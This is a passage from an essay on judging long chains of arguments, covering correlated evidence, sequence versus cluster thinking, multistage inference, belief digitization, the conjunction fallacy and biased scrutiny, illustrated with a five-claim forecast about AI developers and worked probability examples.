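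Viteri and DeDeo suggest that everyday arguments may have the same kind of structure, but the only non-mathematical text they tested was Spinoza's, which had the lowest score. The five-step argument about AI lacks this structure because only one path leads from claim (1) to claim (5). Rereading it any number of times therefore gives no good reason for extra confidence.

### How much an extra argument adds

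Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, ask when more paths to a conclusion should raise confidence in it. They treat the community of mathematicians as a machine that makes random errors, and define the probability of a theorem as the probability that mathematicians in the far future would accept it. Abduction then follows from the ordinary rules of probability, since if B would make A more likely, learning A makes B more likely.

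On Anna's railway line, the signals fail on 10 of 100 evenings. Her train is late on 9 of those 10 evenings and on 18 of the other 90, or 27 in all. A signal failure therefore raises the chance of a late train from 27% to 90%. A late train raises the chance of a signal failure from 10% to 33%, because 9 of the 27 late trains followed one. But the late train is evidence only if someone observes that it is late. If Anna believes it is late only because she suspects a signal failure, her belief is no extra evidence of one.

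Wolpert and Kinney's result about several arguments is easiest to see with odds:

final odds = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ …

Given the arguments already counted, each r is the probability of finding that argument if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Any argument with an r above 1 raises the probability of the claim.

One line of Wolpert and Kinney's derivation wrongly equates this ratio with the odds on the theorem before the new argument arrives. The result still holds because the later lines don't rely on that one. A more serious limitation is their simplifying assumption that mathematicians' present beliefs match the far-future verdict. Without that assumption, agreement between arguments can still make people more confident, but it isn't guaranteed to make them more accurate.

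Suppose three friends tell Ben that Anna's train is late. Ben starts at even odds, and each friend would be three times as likely to say this if the train were late as if it were on time. If each friend has watched the line separately and their errors are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three are repeating the same departure board, the second and third messages add nothing, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. If their errors are partly correlated, the second message might multiply the odds by 1.5 and the third by 1.2, which would give 5.4 to 1, or 84%.

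By the same rule, one strong piece of evidence can outweigh several weak ones. If Ben has reached odds of 27 to 1 that the train was late and Anna then sends a photograph of herself at her destination, he might think the photograph 100 times as likely if the train was on time. The odds that it was late would then fall to 27 to 100, a probability of about 21%. It would take five independent arguments of 3 to 1 to outweigh the photograph, so counting the arguments on each side would mislead him.

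In the AI example, the conclusion had a probability of 0.53 once we allowed for a 0.2 chance that it was true even if the chain failed. A new 3-to-1 argument for claim (4) would raise that claim from 0.7 to 0.875, and the conclusion to 0.61. An equally strong argument for the conclusion itself, from a source unconnected with the chain, would raise the conclusion to 0.77. Such an argument might come from historians finding that early leaders in other technologies often ended up deciding how people used them. It helps more because it doesn't depend on any link in the chain, whereas strengthening claim (4) leaves other links that can still fail.

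In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, recommended that philosophers' reasoning resemble a cable rather than a chain. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but the fibres of a cable may be "ever so slender" as long as they are numerous and closely connected. Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable* opens with this comparison. The arguments that make up the cable have to support the same conclusion, but they shouldn't all be liable to fail for the same reason.

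### Many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick, a former employee of the charity evaluator GiveWell, favoured relying on many weak arguments over one relatively strong one. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Holden Karnofsky acknowledges that his own view overlaps with Sinick's. The idea is easy to try on an ordinary question, such as whether a quantitative degree raises a person's earnings.

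There are at least six reasons to think so. Graduates in these subjects earn more, and many well-paid jobs need quantitative skills. Employers may take the degree as a sign of intelligence. The subjects train people to test their beliefs against clear results. Conventional wisdom favours the claim, and people who enjoy attacking conventional wisdom seem not to dispute it. None of these reasons is strong. For example, the graduates might have earned more whatever they studied, and school mathematics may be enough for most of the jobs. But a sceptic has to rebut all six. If each rebuttal independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 1 in 64.

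This is the chance that all six arguments fail, not the chance that the claim is false, because an argument can survive its critics and still be weak. The six arguments are also not fully independent. Conventional wisdom about these degrees probably comes from seeing that their graduates earn more, so the first and fifth arguments may well fail together. A confidence of around 90% would be easier to defend than 98%.

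Shared sources can be harder to spot than this. An investor might like a company because its industry is growing, respected colleagues are enthusiastic, talented people are joining, and the business plan looks good. If the industry is in a bubble, the bubble could explain the growth, the enthusiasm, the recruits and even the investor's opinion of the plan, so four apparently separate arguments would have one cause. Asking where each argument came from may not reveal this, and it may help more to ask what single mistake would make all of them wrong.

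People can also easily collect weak arguments for whichever side they already favour. Someone who wants to study mathematics could write out the six reasons in ten minutes, and someone who wants to study history could probably write six against it. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* describes Oliver, who claims that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, he says that donating to the opera is best for that too. The best option for one purpose is usually not the best for another, so his second claim looks more like enthusiasm for opera than independent support.

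A partial remedy is to list the arguments on both sides and ask people who disagree for theirs. A better one is to write down, before looking, four to eight things that should be observable if the claim is true, and then check them all. This makes it harder to count only the successes, though it doesn't remove the bias in choosing what to check.

The reasons to rely on many weak arguments are also reasons to be cautious about clever exceptions to a broad pattern. *Beware brittle arguments* (Christiano, 2013) considers trends that seem good overall, such as economic growth, which often improves people's lives but could also increase meat consumption or accidents. Christiano argues that such counterarguments are usually too weak to reverse the overall judgment, because they depend on several uncertain propositions and focus on particular drawbacks. Good developments also tend to help one another,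 so the effect of any one change is likely to be close to the average.

That is a reasonable starting point, but some counterarguments are short. One rests on only two claims, that growth provides more resources for both safe and unsafe AI, and that unsafe AI benefits more from them. If both claims were well supported and the harm were large enough, this argument could rightly outweigh a long list of ordinary benefits. Critics would have to show that the second claim is doubtful, or that growth also makes AI safer in other ways.

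### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky distinguishes two ways of making decisions that correspond to chains and cables. In *sequence thinking*, a person puts every consideration into a single model. They break the decision into questions, make a best guess at each, and accept whatever the guesses imply. In *cluster thinking*, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, notes the conclusion each one leads to, and weighs those conclusions by how reliable each perspective seems.

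He imagines a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then adjusts for doubt. He cuts the estimate for A by 50% to allow for optimistic evidence and by another 50% for doubts about the organisation, leaving a quarter of it. Successive cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave 1 part in 8,000 of the estimate for B. B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which can easily happen when the estimate counts the inhabitants of future colonies.

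A cluster thinker might use the same calculation and choose A. The high estimate counts in favour of B, but only a little, because it is so uncertain. It is outweighed by other evidence: A seems the better organisation, experts prefer it, and charities like it have a better record. Karnofsky says cluster thinking in effect "sandboxes" uncertain models, limiting their influence however extreme their conclusions are. A doubtful argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a doubtful argument that it is 10 times as promising.

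Karnofsky's main reason is that one bad or missing number can ruin a sequence. For example, the economist Robin Hanson argued for signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, using ten propositions that he thought were each 50 to 80% likely. Multiplying them gives about 0.1% to 11%. If one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, the true product is at least 50,000 times lower, even if the other nine estimates are sensible. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person whose reasoning recommends jumping from a height. The person should refuse, however large the calculated benefit, because any correction to the calculation would come from the same impaired judgment.

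Ordinary discounting doesn't create the limit Karnofsky wants. Suppose a model makes one option a million times as good as another, and someone gives the model a 1% chance of being sound. If the options are otherwise equal, the first is still about 10,000 times as good on average. To cap the model's influence, trust in it has to fall about as fast as its estimates grow. Karnofsky partly justifies this by comparison with forecasting systems, in which a component that differed from the rest by a factor of 10 billion would probably contain a coding error. The comparison is convincing when the large number is the doubtful part, but less so when the number is well established, as when a disease affects a thousand times as many people as another. Karnofsky's approach allows for this, because a sufficiently reliable calculation can decide the matter on its own.

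He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, even more than it needs more cluster thinking. Sequence thinking makes assumptions visible, which helps people criticise and improve them. It can also lead to a deeper understanding of a subject and to new ideas that people who deferred to experts or tradition would have dismissed. He prefers cluster thinking for the final choice between known options, though in some science and engineering a calculation is so much more reliable than anything else available that sequence thinking alone is enough.

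This division of labour seems sensible for arguments about advanced AI. The five-step chain is useful for finding out what someone believes and which claims matter most, and a government could use it to decide what to investigate. On its own, it is a poor basis for a drastic policy. But cluster thinking tends to favour whatever seems normal, and Karnofsky admits that it can encourage conformity with bad ideas. If AI creates an unprecedented situation, the record of superficially similar situations may be the least reliable perspective.

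Cluster thinkers can also be frustrating to argue with, because they may find no fault in an argument and still give it little weight. Karnofsky advises asking how uncertain the argument is and whether very different ways of thinking reach the same conclusion. Better evidence for a number that both sides already accept can therefore change a cluster thinker's mind, even though it doesn't change the result of the calculation.

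### Combining arguments by intuition

Cluster thinking relies on people to combine many considerations in their heads, and some evidence suggests they do it badly. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch ran four experiments, each with 118 to 172 participants in the analysis. Participants read fictitious articles or posts in favour of a project or a health check, then rated the proposal on a five-point scale. Some saw one strong argument, and others saw the same argument with three or four more. For renovating a swimming pool, for example, a strong argument was that a new heating system would cut pollution and energy use, and a weak one was that workers would remove scratches from the tiles.

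| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With extra arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre renovation | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| New railway route | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Swimming pool renovation | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Health check, weak extras | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Health check, moderate extras | 3.56 | 4.07 |

In the first experiment, on the cultural centre, the extra arguments helped. Obermaier and Koch suspected that participants had not found them very weak. The health-check experiment supported this explanation, since moderately strong extra arguments raised support and clearly weak ones lowered it. People seem to add arguments together when their strengths are similar, and to average them when some are much weaker than the rest. The topics were unfamiliar and mattered little to the participants, and the weak arguments always came first, so the effect may differ for questions people care about or for lists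 in another order.

Some of this could be reasonable, since a politician who mentions scratched tiles may have run out of better reasons. But that inference works only when someone is choosing arguments to persuade. People who find another weak but genuine argument in their own research have no such reason to lose confidence.

Readers who judge a list of arguments by their overall impression may average the arguments' strengths. It is safer to judge each argument separately, lower its likelihood ratio if it shares a source with the others, and then multiply the ratios. Two independent arguments with ratios of 10 to 1 and 2 to 1 take even odds to 20 to 1. Averaging the ratios gives 6 to 1, which is weaker than the first argument alone.

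## How people lose track of uncertainty between steps

A doctor taps a patient's chest, infers the state of the lungs from the sound, and then infers a diagnosis from the state of the lungs. The sound is an unreliable sign, so she should be less sure of the diagnosis than if she could see the lungs directly. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) gives this as an example of *multistage*, or cascaded, inference, in which each stage relies on conclusions that are themselves uncertain. People usually admit that an early conclusion is doubtful if asked, but they tend to lose track of that doubt when they take the next step.

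### One unreliable report

Suppose one urn holds 90 red balls and 10 blue, and another holds 10 red and 90 blue. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball, and shows it to an agent who reports its colour correctly 70% of the time. The agent says "red". How likely is it that the ball came from the mostly red urn?

In 1,000 rounds, about 500 balls come from each urn. The mostly red urn yields 450 red balls and 50 blue ones. The agent says "red" for 315 of the red balls and, wrongly, for 15 of the blue ones, or 330 in all. The mostly blue urn yields 50 red balls and 450 blue ones, and the agent says "red" for 35 and 135 of them, or 170 in all. So 330 of the 500 reports of "red" are about balls from the mostly red urn, which makes the probability of that urn 66% after such a report, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. Someone who saw the red ball themselves would put that probability at 90%,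 or 9 to 1.

If H is the hypothesis about the urn, E is the event that the ball is red, and R is the report that it is red, then:

P(R|H) = P(R|E)P(E|H) + P(R|not E)P(not E|H)

People tend to neglect the last term, which covers false reports. When the mostly blue urn was the source, the report of "red" was false in 135 of those 170 cases.

### Experiments on multistage inference

US Army researchers studied this problem because intelligence analysts often work from unreliable reports. In *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, Johnson (1974) gave urn problems to 22 soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. In the main set of 60 problems, an agent reported on five draws from one urn, and the agent's reliability ranged from 60% to 100%. The soldiers had to choose the likelier urn and state the odds in its favour. They chose the wrong urn only once in 1,320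 answers, but their odds were often very inaccurate.

Of the 21 soldiers whose odds Johnson analysed, 20 said they multiplied the odds for a single ball by the surplus of one colour over the other, and then by the agent's reliability. With the urns above and an agent who is 70% reliable, this method gives 9 × 1 × 0.7, or 6.3 to 1, for a report of three red balls and two blue. The correct odds are 1.9 to 1. For five red balls the method gives 31.5 to 1, which is close to the correct 28 to 1. If the agent is perfectly reliable, it gives 45 to 1 for five red balls, but the correct odds are 59,049 to 1.

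The soldiers' odds were too cautious on most problems. As the agent's reliability fell, they lowered their odds too little, and at 60% reliability their odds were generally too extreme. The best description Johnson found was that each soldier multiplied the odds he would have given for a perfectly reliable agent by the agent's reliability. This rule accounted for 67% of the variation in the odds, compared with about 10% for the correct formula. If an agent is right half the time, his reports are worthless and should leave the odds even, but the rule would turn 9 to 1 into 4.5 to 1.

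In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, Johnson and Halpin (1974) gave 18 enlisted men 24 problems about identifying an enemy division, and varied the number of stages between the evidence and the division. Some problems gave evidence about the division directly. Others gave evidence about a battalion, which indicated the type of division, or about a company, which indicated the type of battalion. The men's estimates became more extreme, relative to the correct ones, as the number of stages increased.

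*The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) proposed what became the standard explanation, that people treat the most likely outcome of one stage as true and ignore what would follow from the others. In the urn problem, someone who reasoned purely this way would assume the ball was red and give odds of 9 to 1. Johnson described a milder form, in which people first judge the evidence as if it were reliable and then lower their answer slightly, as his soldiers seemed to do.

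Whether people are too cautious or too extreme depends on the task. Slovic and colleagues reported that people usually infer too little from reliable evidence in single-stage tasks, a tendency known as conservatism, and that experiments on multistage inference had "consistently" found the opposite. Johnson's results are more mixed. The soldiers in his study seem to have both inferred too little from several draws combined and trusted unreliable agents too much, and which mistake was larger depended on the problem. An informal argument with a single line of support has few pieces of evidence to combine and many doubtful stages, so the second mistake is the bigger danger there.

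### Testimony in court

By the end of 1973, a psychology journal had published a special issue on the subject. *Concluding Comments About the Special Issue on Hierarchical Inference* (Schum, 1973) described events as links in an often long chain from what people observe to the hypothesis they care about. Schum then spent years studying legal evidence, where a juror has to decide whether to believe a witness, and then what the reported event implies about guilt.

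Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, asked people to judge the same evidence in several ways that should have given the same answer. When people had to combine a large amount of testimony in their heads, they sometimes treated contradictory testimony as if it were corroborating. They also overvalued redundant testimony, in effect counting it twice. If one witness says the defendant's car was outside the bank and another says it wasn't, the second statement should weaken the case, but a juror who remembers only that two people talked about the car may think it strengthens it.

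These inconsistencies disappeared when people judged the fine details of the same evidence. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the detailed judgments agreed with one another. Someone who overestimates the honesty of every witness can be consistent and still be wrong.

### Treating a probable claim as true

The best-guess account reappeared decades later as *belief digitization*, which means treating a probable claim as certain when reasoning further from it. Suppose a furry animal in the distance has a 70% chance of being a rabbit and a 30% chance of being a skunk, and that 80% of rabbits hop but only 2% of skunks do. The chance that the animal hops is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 57%. Someone who digitizes assumes the animal is a rabbit and therefore estimates the chance at 80%.

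*Belief digitization* (Samuel Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies in which participants learned about two hypotheses that both fitted some information, one more plausible than the other. Participants acknowledged that the less plausible hypothesis might be true, but then ignored it when making predictions. This happened whether the difference in plausibility came from simplicity, fit with the evidence, or probabilities stated by the experimenters.

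*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015), an earlier paper on some of these studies, describes the method in detail. Participants considered a lake that had lost two kinds of animal. One species of snail could have caused both losses, or two other species could have caused one each. Most participants preferred the simpler explanation. They then estimated the chance that the lake also had a bacterial problem, which each explanation would produce either "occasionally" or "usually". The table gives the average estimates, in percent, from participants who favoured the likelier possibility throughout (72 to 91 per experiment). In the last two experiments, participants simply learned that one species had a 65% chance of being present and another a 35% chance.

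| What participants did or were told | "Occasionally" for both | "Usually" for the likelier one | "Usually" for the less likely one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an explanation | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| Rated the chance of each explanation | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| Learned the 65% and 35% chances | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| Learned those and exact figures for "occasionally" and "usually" | 34 | 65 | 48 |

In the first three experiments, participants considered only what the likelier possibility implied. In the second experiment, they did this even though they gave the less likely possibility, the complex explanation, a 34% chance on average.

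Unlike the earlier ones, the fourth experiment gave figures with the words, 20% for "occasionally" and 80% for "usually". The correct answers were then 20, 59 and 41. Participants no longer ignored the less likely possibility, but they still gave it too little weight. It raised their estimate by 14 points when it should have added 21. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people treat the question as a mathematical problem once they have all the numbers. The 2020 paper attributes digitization to the difficulty of simulating outcomes in more than one hypothetical world.

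A weakness of the second and third experiments is the small size of the effect to be detected. Even the likelier possibility moved the estimates by only about 10 and 5 points, so a perfect reasoner who read the words the same way would have let the less likely one move them by roughly 5 and 3.

### Predicting share prices

Johnson and Hill (2017) found much larger effects in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*. Their participants read, for example, that a foreign government was deciding whether to raise or cut public spending and that its leader was considering an increase. On average, they gave the likelier event in these problems a chance of about 83%. They then estimated the chance that the US stock market would go up. They said 29% when a market gain was unlikely whatever the government did, 73% when it was likely only after the likelier decision, and 30% when it was likely only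 after the less likely decision. Their other answers implied about 38% for that last case. The results for shares in individual companies were similar.

In another version, participants read that analysts saw a 70% chance that spending would rise and a 30% chance that it would be cut. They then predicted the level of a share index three months later. The 30% possibility still made no difference. When it favoured the market, the average prediction was a gain of 0.37%, compared with 0.33% when neither outcome favoured the market. The correct figure was about 1.75%.

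Participants in that version may have predicted only the most likely level of the index, in which case they were right to ignore the 30% possibility. Johnson and Hill reply that the result would require everyone to have read the question this way. That reading is still quite natural, but it can't explain the lake experiment with stated chances of 65% and 35%, which asked for a probability. The two studies together are therefore more convincing than either alone.

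Participants' use of the less likely possibility had almost no correlation with their self-rated investing experience (0.02) or knowledge (−0.02). They were online volunteers, so this is weak evidence about professional investors. Johnson and Hill also mention an exception from other research, in which people were more likely to consider several possibilities if some were dangerous.

### The five claims about AI

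Someone reading the AI argument in ordinary prose might think it very likely that AI systems will do most AI research by 2032, and then treat this as certain. Given that, a several-fold speed-up also seems likely, so the reader accepts that too. A reader who does this at every step counts only the doubt about the last claim, and ends with a credence of 0.9 instead of 0.41. The reader may still feel careful, having considered a sensible doubt about each claim.

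The same habit can make people underconfident. Suppose a reader's credence in claim (4), that rivals cannot catch up within a year, falls from 0.55 to 0.45. With the earlier fallback of 0.2, the probability of the conclusion should fall only from 0.46 to 0.41. But a reader who digitizes switches from treating claim (4) as true to treating it as false, so their probability for the conclusion falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Johnson and Hill suspect that investors overreact to news in a similar way, because a move from 70% to 30% feels like a move from certainty to impossibility.

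Writing down a number for every claim probably helps, judging by the last lake experiment, but people who multiply probabilities explicitly can still end up with an estimate that is far too low.

### Compound events and detailed stories

People misjudge chains even when they know the probability of every step. Maya Bar-Hillel showed this in 1973 by offering people bets on marbles. One bet paid out if a single draw from a bag of half red marbles was red. Another paid out if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9^7, or 0.48. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins with probability 0.52.

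Slovic and colleagues report an explanation from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people start from a convenient number, here the 0.9 or 0.1 for one draw, and adjust it too little. The bets show only a small error, since misjudging 0.48 by three percentage points is enough to choose wrongly. The same habit could cause a larger error in the AI chain, where the largest doubt about any single claim is 0.3 but the chance that at least one claim is false is 0.59.

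People can even judge a compound event to be more likely than one of its parts. This is an error, called the *conjunction fallacy*, because "A and B" can never be more probable than A. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student with a strong concern for social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. In a study closer to this report's subject, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

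The main dispute is over what participants think the question means. "Probable" can mean something like "plausible" in everyday speech, and "Linda is a bank teller" may suggest that she isn't a feminist when it appears beside the longer description. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been a leading critic of the usual interpretation. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Conjunction controversy or how they nail it down*, one reader blames how people use the word "probable", and another replies that further experiments are widely thought to have refuted Gigerenzer.

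Some of Tversky and Kahneman's results support the critics. They asked participants what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When asked instead how many men out of 100 were in each group, only about 25% did. But more than half of participants still made the mistake about Linda when the shorter option said that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. The forecasters each saw only one version, so they could not have misread one option by contrasting it with the other.

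Wording therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it. Some of the forecasters may not have thought of any reason for a suspension until they read one in the question. It is reasonable to learn from a scenario this way, but the extra detail should then raise the estimate for a suspension on its own by at least as much. Likewise, if the five claims about AI make it easier to imagine one developer settling how the technology is used, a reader should become more confident in that outcome, but remain less confident in the whole story than in the outcome alone.

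### When rounding up is reasonable

Nobody can keep track of every possibility in a long argument, since five claims that may each be true or false have 32 combinations and twenty have more than a million. Johnson and Hill point out that people who can follow only one possibility at a time do best to choose the most likely one. As with the earlier correction for a flawed argument, the resulting error is the chance of the neglected possibility multiplied by the gap between the two predictions. For the rabbit and the skunk, this is 0.3 × 0.78, or 23 percentage points. It would be zero if skunks hopped as often as rabbits. Treating the most likely possibility as certain therefore causes little error when the alternative is very unlikely or would lead to much the same prediction.

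Dellsén and Trpin, in *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, used computer simulations to see when it pays to treat uncertain evidence as certain. Their opening example is a person who hears a thud and finds the bins knocked over. A raccoon would explain this best, but the person may also have heard a car door, which would point to a human. The person could follow any of three rules:

- Treat all the evidence as certain, and conclude that a human did it.
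- Ignore the uncertain evidence, and conclude that a raccoon did it.
- Accept only what holds either way, that some animal or person did it and not the wind.

The simulated reasoners had to infer the bias of a coin from tosses that they sometimes misperceived. They gained points for true conclusions, more for more specific ones, and lost points for false conclusions. Dellsén and Trpin tried 780 combinations of settings, with 1,000 rounds for each possible bias. In the standard case, with ten tosses, seven possible biases and equal rewards and penalties, the third rule did best. With only three possible biases, the two bolder rules often did better. They also did at least as well as the third rule when there were 100 tosses and no penalty for mistakes. With ten tosses, eleven possible biases and a heavy penalty, the third rule was clearly better.

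The setup partly guaranteed that last result. In the harshest setting, a correct answer scored zero and a mistake lost ten points. The cautious conclusion is true whenever either of the bolder ones is, so it could not score lower than they did. The results for balanced scoring are more informative. The simulations also test only one inference at a time. In a long argument, a false conclusion early on can spoil every later step, so boldness is riskier there than in a single inference about a coin.

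Anna can reasonably treat missing her connection as certain when she texts the committee that she will be late, because a wrong text is easy to correct. If she is deciding whether to go home, she should remember the 0.2 chance that she will make the connection. A government can likewise assume claim (1) while working out what might follow from it. Before spending money on the conclusion, it should account for its doubt about claim (1) and about each later claim it has assumed.

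## How bias, mood and order of exposure change conclusions

Overestimating the probabilities of all five claims about AI by 0.05 raises their product from 0.41 to 0.55, and underestimating them all by 0.05 lowers it to 0.30. Independent errors of the same size usually change the product much less. If a separate coin toss decides whether each probability is 0.05 too high or too low, all five are too high in only one of the 32 equally likely patterns, and the product stays within 0.04 of the right answer in 20 of them.

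The difference between shared and independent errors grows with the length of the chain. If twenty claims each have a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.12. Overestimating every probability by 0.05 raises the product to 0.36, while independent errors of that size typically change it by about a quarter of its value. Averaging estimates from more people reduces independent errors but not a shared bias, so a hundred people who all hope for the same answer will still overestimate its probability.

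A bias shared by all five numbers needs a common cause. The reader may want the conclusion to be true or already believe it, may have read the arguments in an order that skewed their judgment, or may have written down all the numbers while in a bad mood.

### Unequal scrutiny

*Motivated reasoning* is steering one's reasoning, usually without noticing, towards the conclusion one wants. A person can examine each argument honestly and still go wrong by examining some much more closely than others. Motivated reasoning rarely involves accepting obvious nonsense.

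Bias can affect which steps people question. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) report two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. Someone who likes the idea of a dominant AI company might accept claim (3), that one developer gains a large lead, without examining it, but spend an evening looking for flaws in an essay about how rivals catch up. Nearly every argument about the future has flaws, so whichever one they examine more closely will look worse.

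People can also bias a conclusion by choosing when to stop checking. Suppose a reader's first estimate for each claim is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The reader likes the conclusion, so they accept the high estimates, redo the low ones once because those look wrong, and keep the second answer. Three quarters of the final estimates will be too high. This adds 0.025 to each estimate on average and raises the average product from 0.41 to 0.47.

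Standards can shift too. In an experiment published in 2005 by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, which the philosopher Susanna Siegel discusses in *Rationalization, Belief, and Inference*, participants evaluated an applicant for police chief named either Michael or Michelle. The applicant had either plenty of experience on the streets and little formal education, or the reverse. Participants gave identical qualifications the same marks for both names, but they considered education more important to the job when Michael was educated than when he was streetwise. They did not adjust the importance of education in this way for Michelle.

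Siegel doubts that the participants' stated criterion was their real reason, because they would have stated a different one if Michael had had the other strength. One commenter replied that the criterion, once people had thought of it, might still help to sustain their verdict. Either way, if the author of a long argument reached the conclusion first and found the premises later, a critic who refutes one premise may only prompt the author to find another.

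The experiment's results have not held up well. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated it with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science* (2020). Men slightly favoured the female candidate, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and women had no consistent preference. Participants overall did not shift their criteria, but those who considered themselves especially objective shifted theirs in favour of women. Of 194 researchers who tried to predict the results, 184 had expected men to favour the male candidate.

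Attitudes may have changed in fifteen years, participants may now worry about looking sexist, or the original result may have been a fluke. Tierney and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since people who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman. The 2005 study still clearly illustrates how people could shift their standards, but it is poor evidence of how often they do.

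### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) report the most famous experiment on unequal scrutiny in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states. They varied which method went with which result, so neither side always had the better study.

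The students saw each study's results first, then its methods, criticisms of it and replies to the criticisms. They answered on scales from −8 to 8.

| Average answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done was the study finding deterrence? | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done was the study finding no deterrence? | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty, after both studies | 1.5 | −1.7 |

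Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought that the study they agreed with was better, and each said that the mixed evidence had made them more convinced. After seeing only the results, both groups reported moving in the direction of the evidence. The study that found deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards the death penalty, and the other study moved supporters 0.7 points and opponents 0.9 points away from it. After reading the details, supporters said that each study had made them more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said that each had made them less so. The extra detail apparently gave both sides more to argue with, so long documents may have the same problem.

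Later researchers questioned the changes of mind because the students had reported these themselves, and people may be poor judges of how their own attitudes change. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, and polarisation when people reported their own change of attitude on capital punishment. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after has found polarisation. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao report that a few people do move from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, while others who seem to polarise have only moved from no opinion to a moderate one. These findings are compatible, because a few people can become more extreme without moving the average.

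Guess and Coppock also noticed that the original experiment had no control condition. Every student read the same mix of evidence, so nobody knew what they would have said after reading a different mix. Guess and Coppock first repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people online and got much the same answers. Supporters reported moving 2.58 points towards the death penalty, and opponents 3.06 points away from it. But when they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both groups moved in the direction of the evidence.

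People seem to judge studies by whether they agree with the findings. The more alarming claim, that balanced evidence makes people who disagree move further apart, looks mostly wrong. This bias is still harmful in a long argument, because a reader who made a mistake at claim (1) will be slow to accept the evidence against it while building claims (2) to (5) on that mistake.

### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

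A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a bad study, so an engineer who reads that somebody has built a perpetual motion machine is right to look for a mistake before concluding that the laws of physics are wrong.

Suppose a person has good grounds for a credence of 0.9 in some claim, and any study of it has a 0.7 chance of being sound. Sound studies always get the right answer, and unsound ones are right half the time. In 1,000 such cases, the study supports the claim in 780, and 630 of those studies (81%) are sound. It contradicts the claim in the other 220, and 70 of those (32%) are sound. The person should therefore be much more suspicious of a study that contradicts the claim than of one that supports it, even before looking at the methods of either.

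The contrary study should still lower their credence considerably, from 0.9 to 0.61, because the claim is true in 135 of the 220 cases where a study contradicts it. If they then read an equally good study that supports the claim, their credence should return to 0.9. On these assumptions, a mixed pair of studies never justifies a credence above 0.9. Someone who ends up higher has counted their belief twice, first in concluding that the contrary study was flawed and then in treating the flaw as new support for the belief.

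Two people can reasonably disagree more after reading the same thing if they know different things about it. For example, one might know that comparisons between neighbouring states are usually unreliable, and the other might know the same about studies over time. Whether the growing disagreement is reasonable depends on whether their initial confidence came from a source independent of what they are judging. In a long chain, a reader who dismisses an objection to claim (4) because the argument has been so convincing up to that point is using the argument itself as grounds for rejecting the objection.

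Belief and desire usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one causes unequal scrutiny. One way to separate them is to study people who believe that home care is better for children but who use day care, or plan to. They presumably hope to learn that day care is just as good. In a 2011 experiment by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, such people preferred whichever research method gave the answer they hoped for. In a much larger study by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues re-analysed, people instead preferred whichever method agreed with their existing beliefs. Parents, who had more at stake, were no more or less biased than people who only planned to have children.

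Desires are difficult to measure, and the researchers planned this re-analysis after Ebersole had collected the data, so the results aren't conclusive. But they suggest that much apparent wishful thinking is ordinary reliance on earlier beliefs, which is partly defensible. Accusing someone of believing in AI risk or AI progress because they want to is therefore a weaker criticism than it sounds.

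### Why order should make no difference

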